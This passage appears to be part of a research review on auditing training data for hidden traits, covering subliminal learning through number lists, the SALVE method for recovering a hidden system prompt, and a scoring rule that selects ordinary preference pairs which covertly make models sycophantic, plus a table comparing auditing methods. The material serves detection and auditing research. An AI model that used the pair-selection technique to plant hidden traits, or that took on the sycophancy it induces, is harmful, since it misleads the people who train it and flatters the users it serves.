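Ordinary activation scores can't reveal the teacher's preference, at least in the number experiments. Hadley and Gultepe ran 512 number lists from an animal-loving teacher and 512 from an unmodified one through the original model. The difference between the average activations had no detectable relation to the animal. Gradients did somewhat better when the researchers had created the preference by steering. They pointed partly towards the animal's direction, more clearly in Gemma than in Llama. Gradients revealed nothing when the preference came from a system prompt. The researchers add that they would probably not have recognized even the successful cases without knowing the right directions in advance.

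Auditors can sometimes read the trait from a trained model, as Minder and colleagues did when they recovered "cat" from a shift in activations, but this requires someone to train on the data first.

Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, found a way to expose the trait beforehand. They look for the system prompt that best explains the data. If a model wrote the responses under a hidden prompt *s*\*, the average loss of the same model under another prompt *s* is

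$$
\text{loss}(s) = \text{constant} + \mathrm{KL}\left(p(\cdot\mid x, s^*)\,\Vert\, p(\cdot\mid x, s)\right)
$$

The KL term measures how much the two prompts' predictions differ, averaged over the questions *x*. It is never negative and is zero when *s* is the hidden prompt, so no other prompt can fit the data better. Their method, SALVE, searches for it without changing the model's weights:

1. Put 128 adjustable vectors where the system prompt would go, and train them until the model predicts the data as well as possible.
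2. Ask the model to repeat its system prompt. It often puts the meaning of the vectors into words.
3. Build the answer sentence by sentence. At each step, try several continuations as real system prompts and keep those that best predict 256 training examples.

On number lists from Qwen2.5-7B, SALVE identified the right animal in 18 of 20 runs, and a related method that also asks the model to put trained vectors into words did so in 17. Six methods that used gradients to search for a prompt directly never identified it. GPT-5.4-mini, which read examples from the data and proposed prompts over many rounds, also never identified it. One of its proposals was "You are a strict numeric puzzle solver", which fairly describes everything visible in the text.

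SALVE also found the preferred animal in data that had failed to change the student. Two Llama models barely changed under the usual training, but they picked up the preference when the researchers added 16 random tokens to the system prompt or trained only the token embeddings. A dataset that seems harmless after one training run may therefore carry a trait that a different training method would bring out.

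### From number lists to preference pairs

Real preference data can have similar effects. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (2026) introduced a way to select ordinary pairs that together teach a chosen trait. For a system prompt *s* that describes the trait, each pair receives the score

$$
w = \log\frac{p(y_c\mid x, s)}{p(y_r\mid x, s)} - \log\frac{p(y_c\mid x)}{p(y_r\mid x)}
$$

which measures how much the prompt increases a model's preference for the chosen response. Suppose the two log ratios are 1 and −2. The score is 3, so the pair favours the trait even if neither response mentions it.

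Hu and colleagues used this score, adjusted for length, to select 25,000 of the 740,000 pairs in Tülu 2.5, an older preference dataset. Training on them made five models more sycophantic, including four unrelated to the model that had scored the pairs. The researchers then ran SALVE on the selected pairs three times with each model and had an LLM guess the trait from each recovered prompt. For almost every model, the LLM guessed correctly from at least one prompt, but it almost never did so from prompts recovered from randomly selected pairs. The recovered prompts can contain nonsense, such as one that promises only compliments and then adds "I'm very judgmental about carbs".

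Blank and colleagues tried the same selection on the Olmo 3 preference pairs written by two Qwen models. With Ai2's training settings, training on the 25,000 highest-scoring pairs made a model no more sycophantic than training on 25,000 random ones. Other settings gave a difference of less than 3%. The selection did work on Tülu 2.5, so its failure on Olmo 3 is further evidence that the trait is spread across the Qwen pairs.

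SALVE describes the dataset as a whole, so it doesn't need a subset of examples that is responsible for the trait. Running it on the Qwen pairs would be a good test of whether it can find a trait that nobody planted, and Hu and colleagues name Blank and colleagues' work as a natural next step. But a single prompt can describe only the strongest effects of a dataset, so it might leave out sycophancy and describe differences in length or quality instead.

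### What each approach needs, costs and misses

The dollar figures below are Xiao and Aranguri's costs for ranking OLMo 2's 378,000 preference pairs for one behaviour.

| Approach | Needs | Main cost | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Agreed definitions | 8,700 hours for 260,000 pairs | Small subsets, if they read only a sample |
| Text search | A telltale word or phrase | Almost nothing | Habits without fixed wording |
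| LLM judge | A rubric for a suspected trait | $500 | Traits that nobody suspects or that the text doesn't show |
| TURF | One bad answer from the model | LLM descriptions of every example | Features that the descriptions leave out |
| Autoencoder on text embeddings | Preference pairs | Two embeddings per pair and about 10,000 LLM labels | Rare patterns |
| Trait direction | Model weights and contrasting responses | $30, plus building the direction | Data that teaches a trait without resembling it |
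| Clustering activations | Model weights, plus an autoencoder or a second checkpoint | Training the autoencoder and reading the clusters | Rare subsets, and whether a cluster caused the behaviour |
| Gradients | Model weights and a sample of the behaviour | $320, plus collecting the sample | Traits spread thinly over many examples |
| Comparing checkpoints | Models from before and after training | Running the same texts through both | Which examples were responsible |
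| SALVE | Model weights and the dataset | Training 128 vectors and testing about 770 candidate prompts | Weaker effects, and which examples were responsible |
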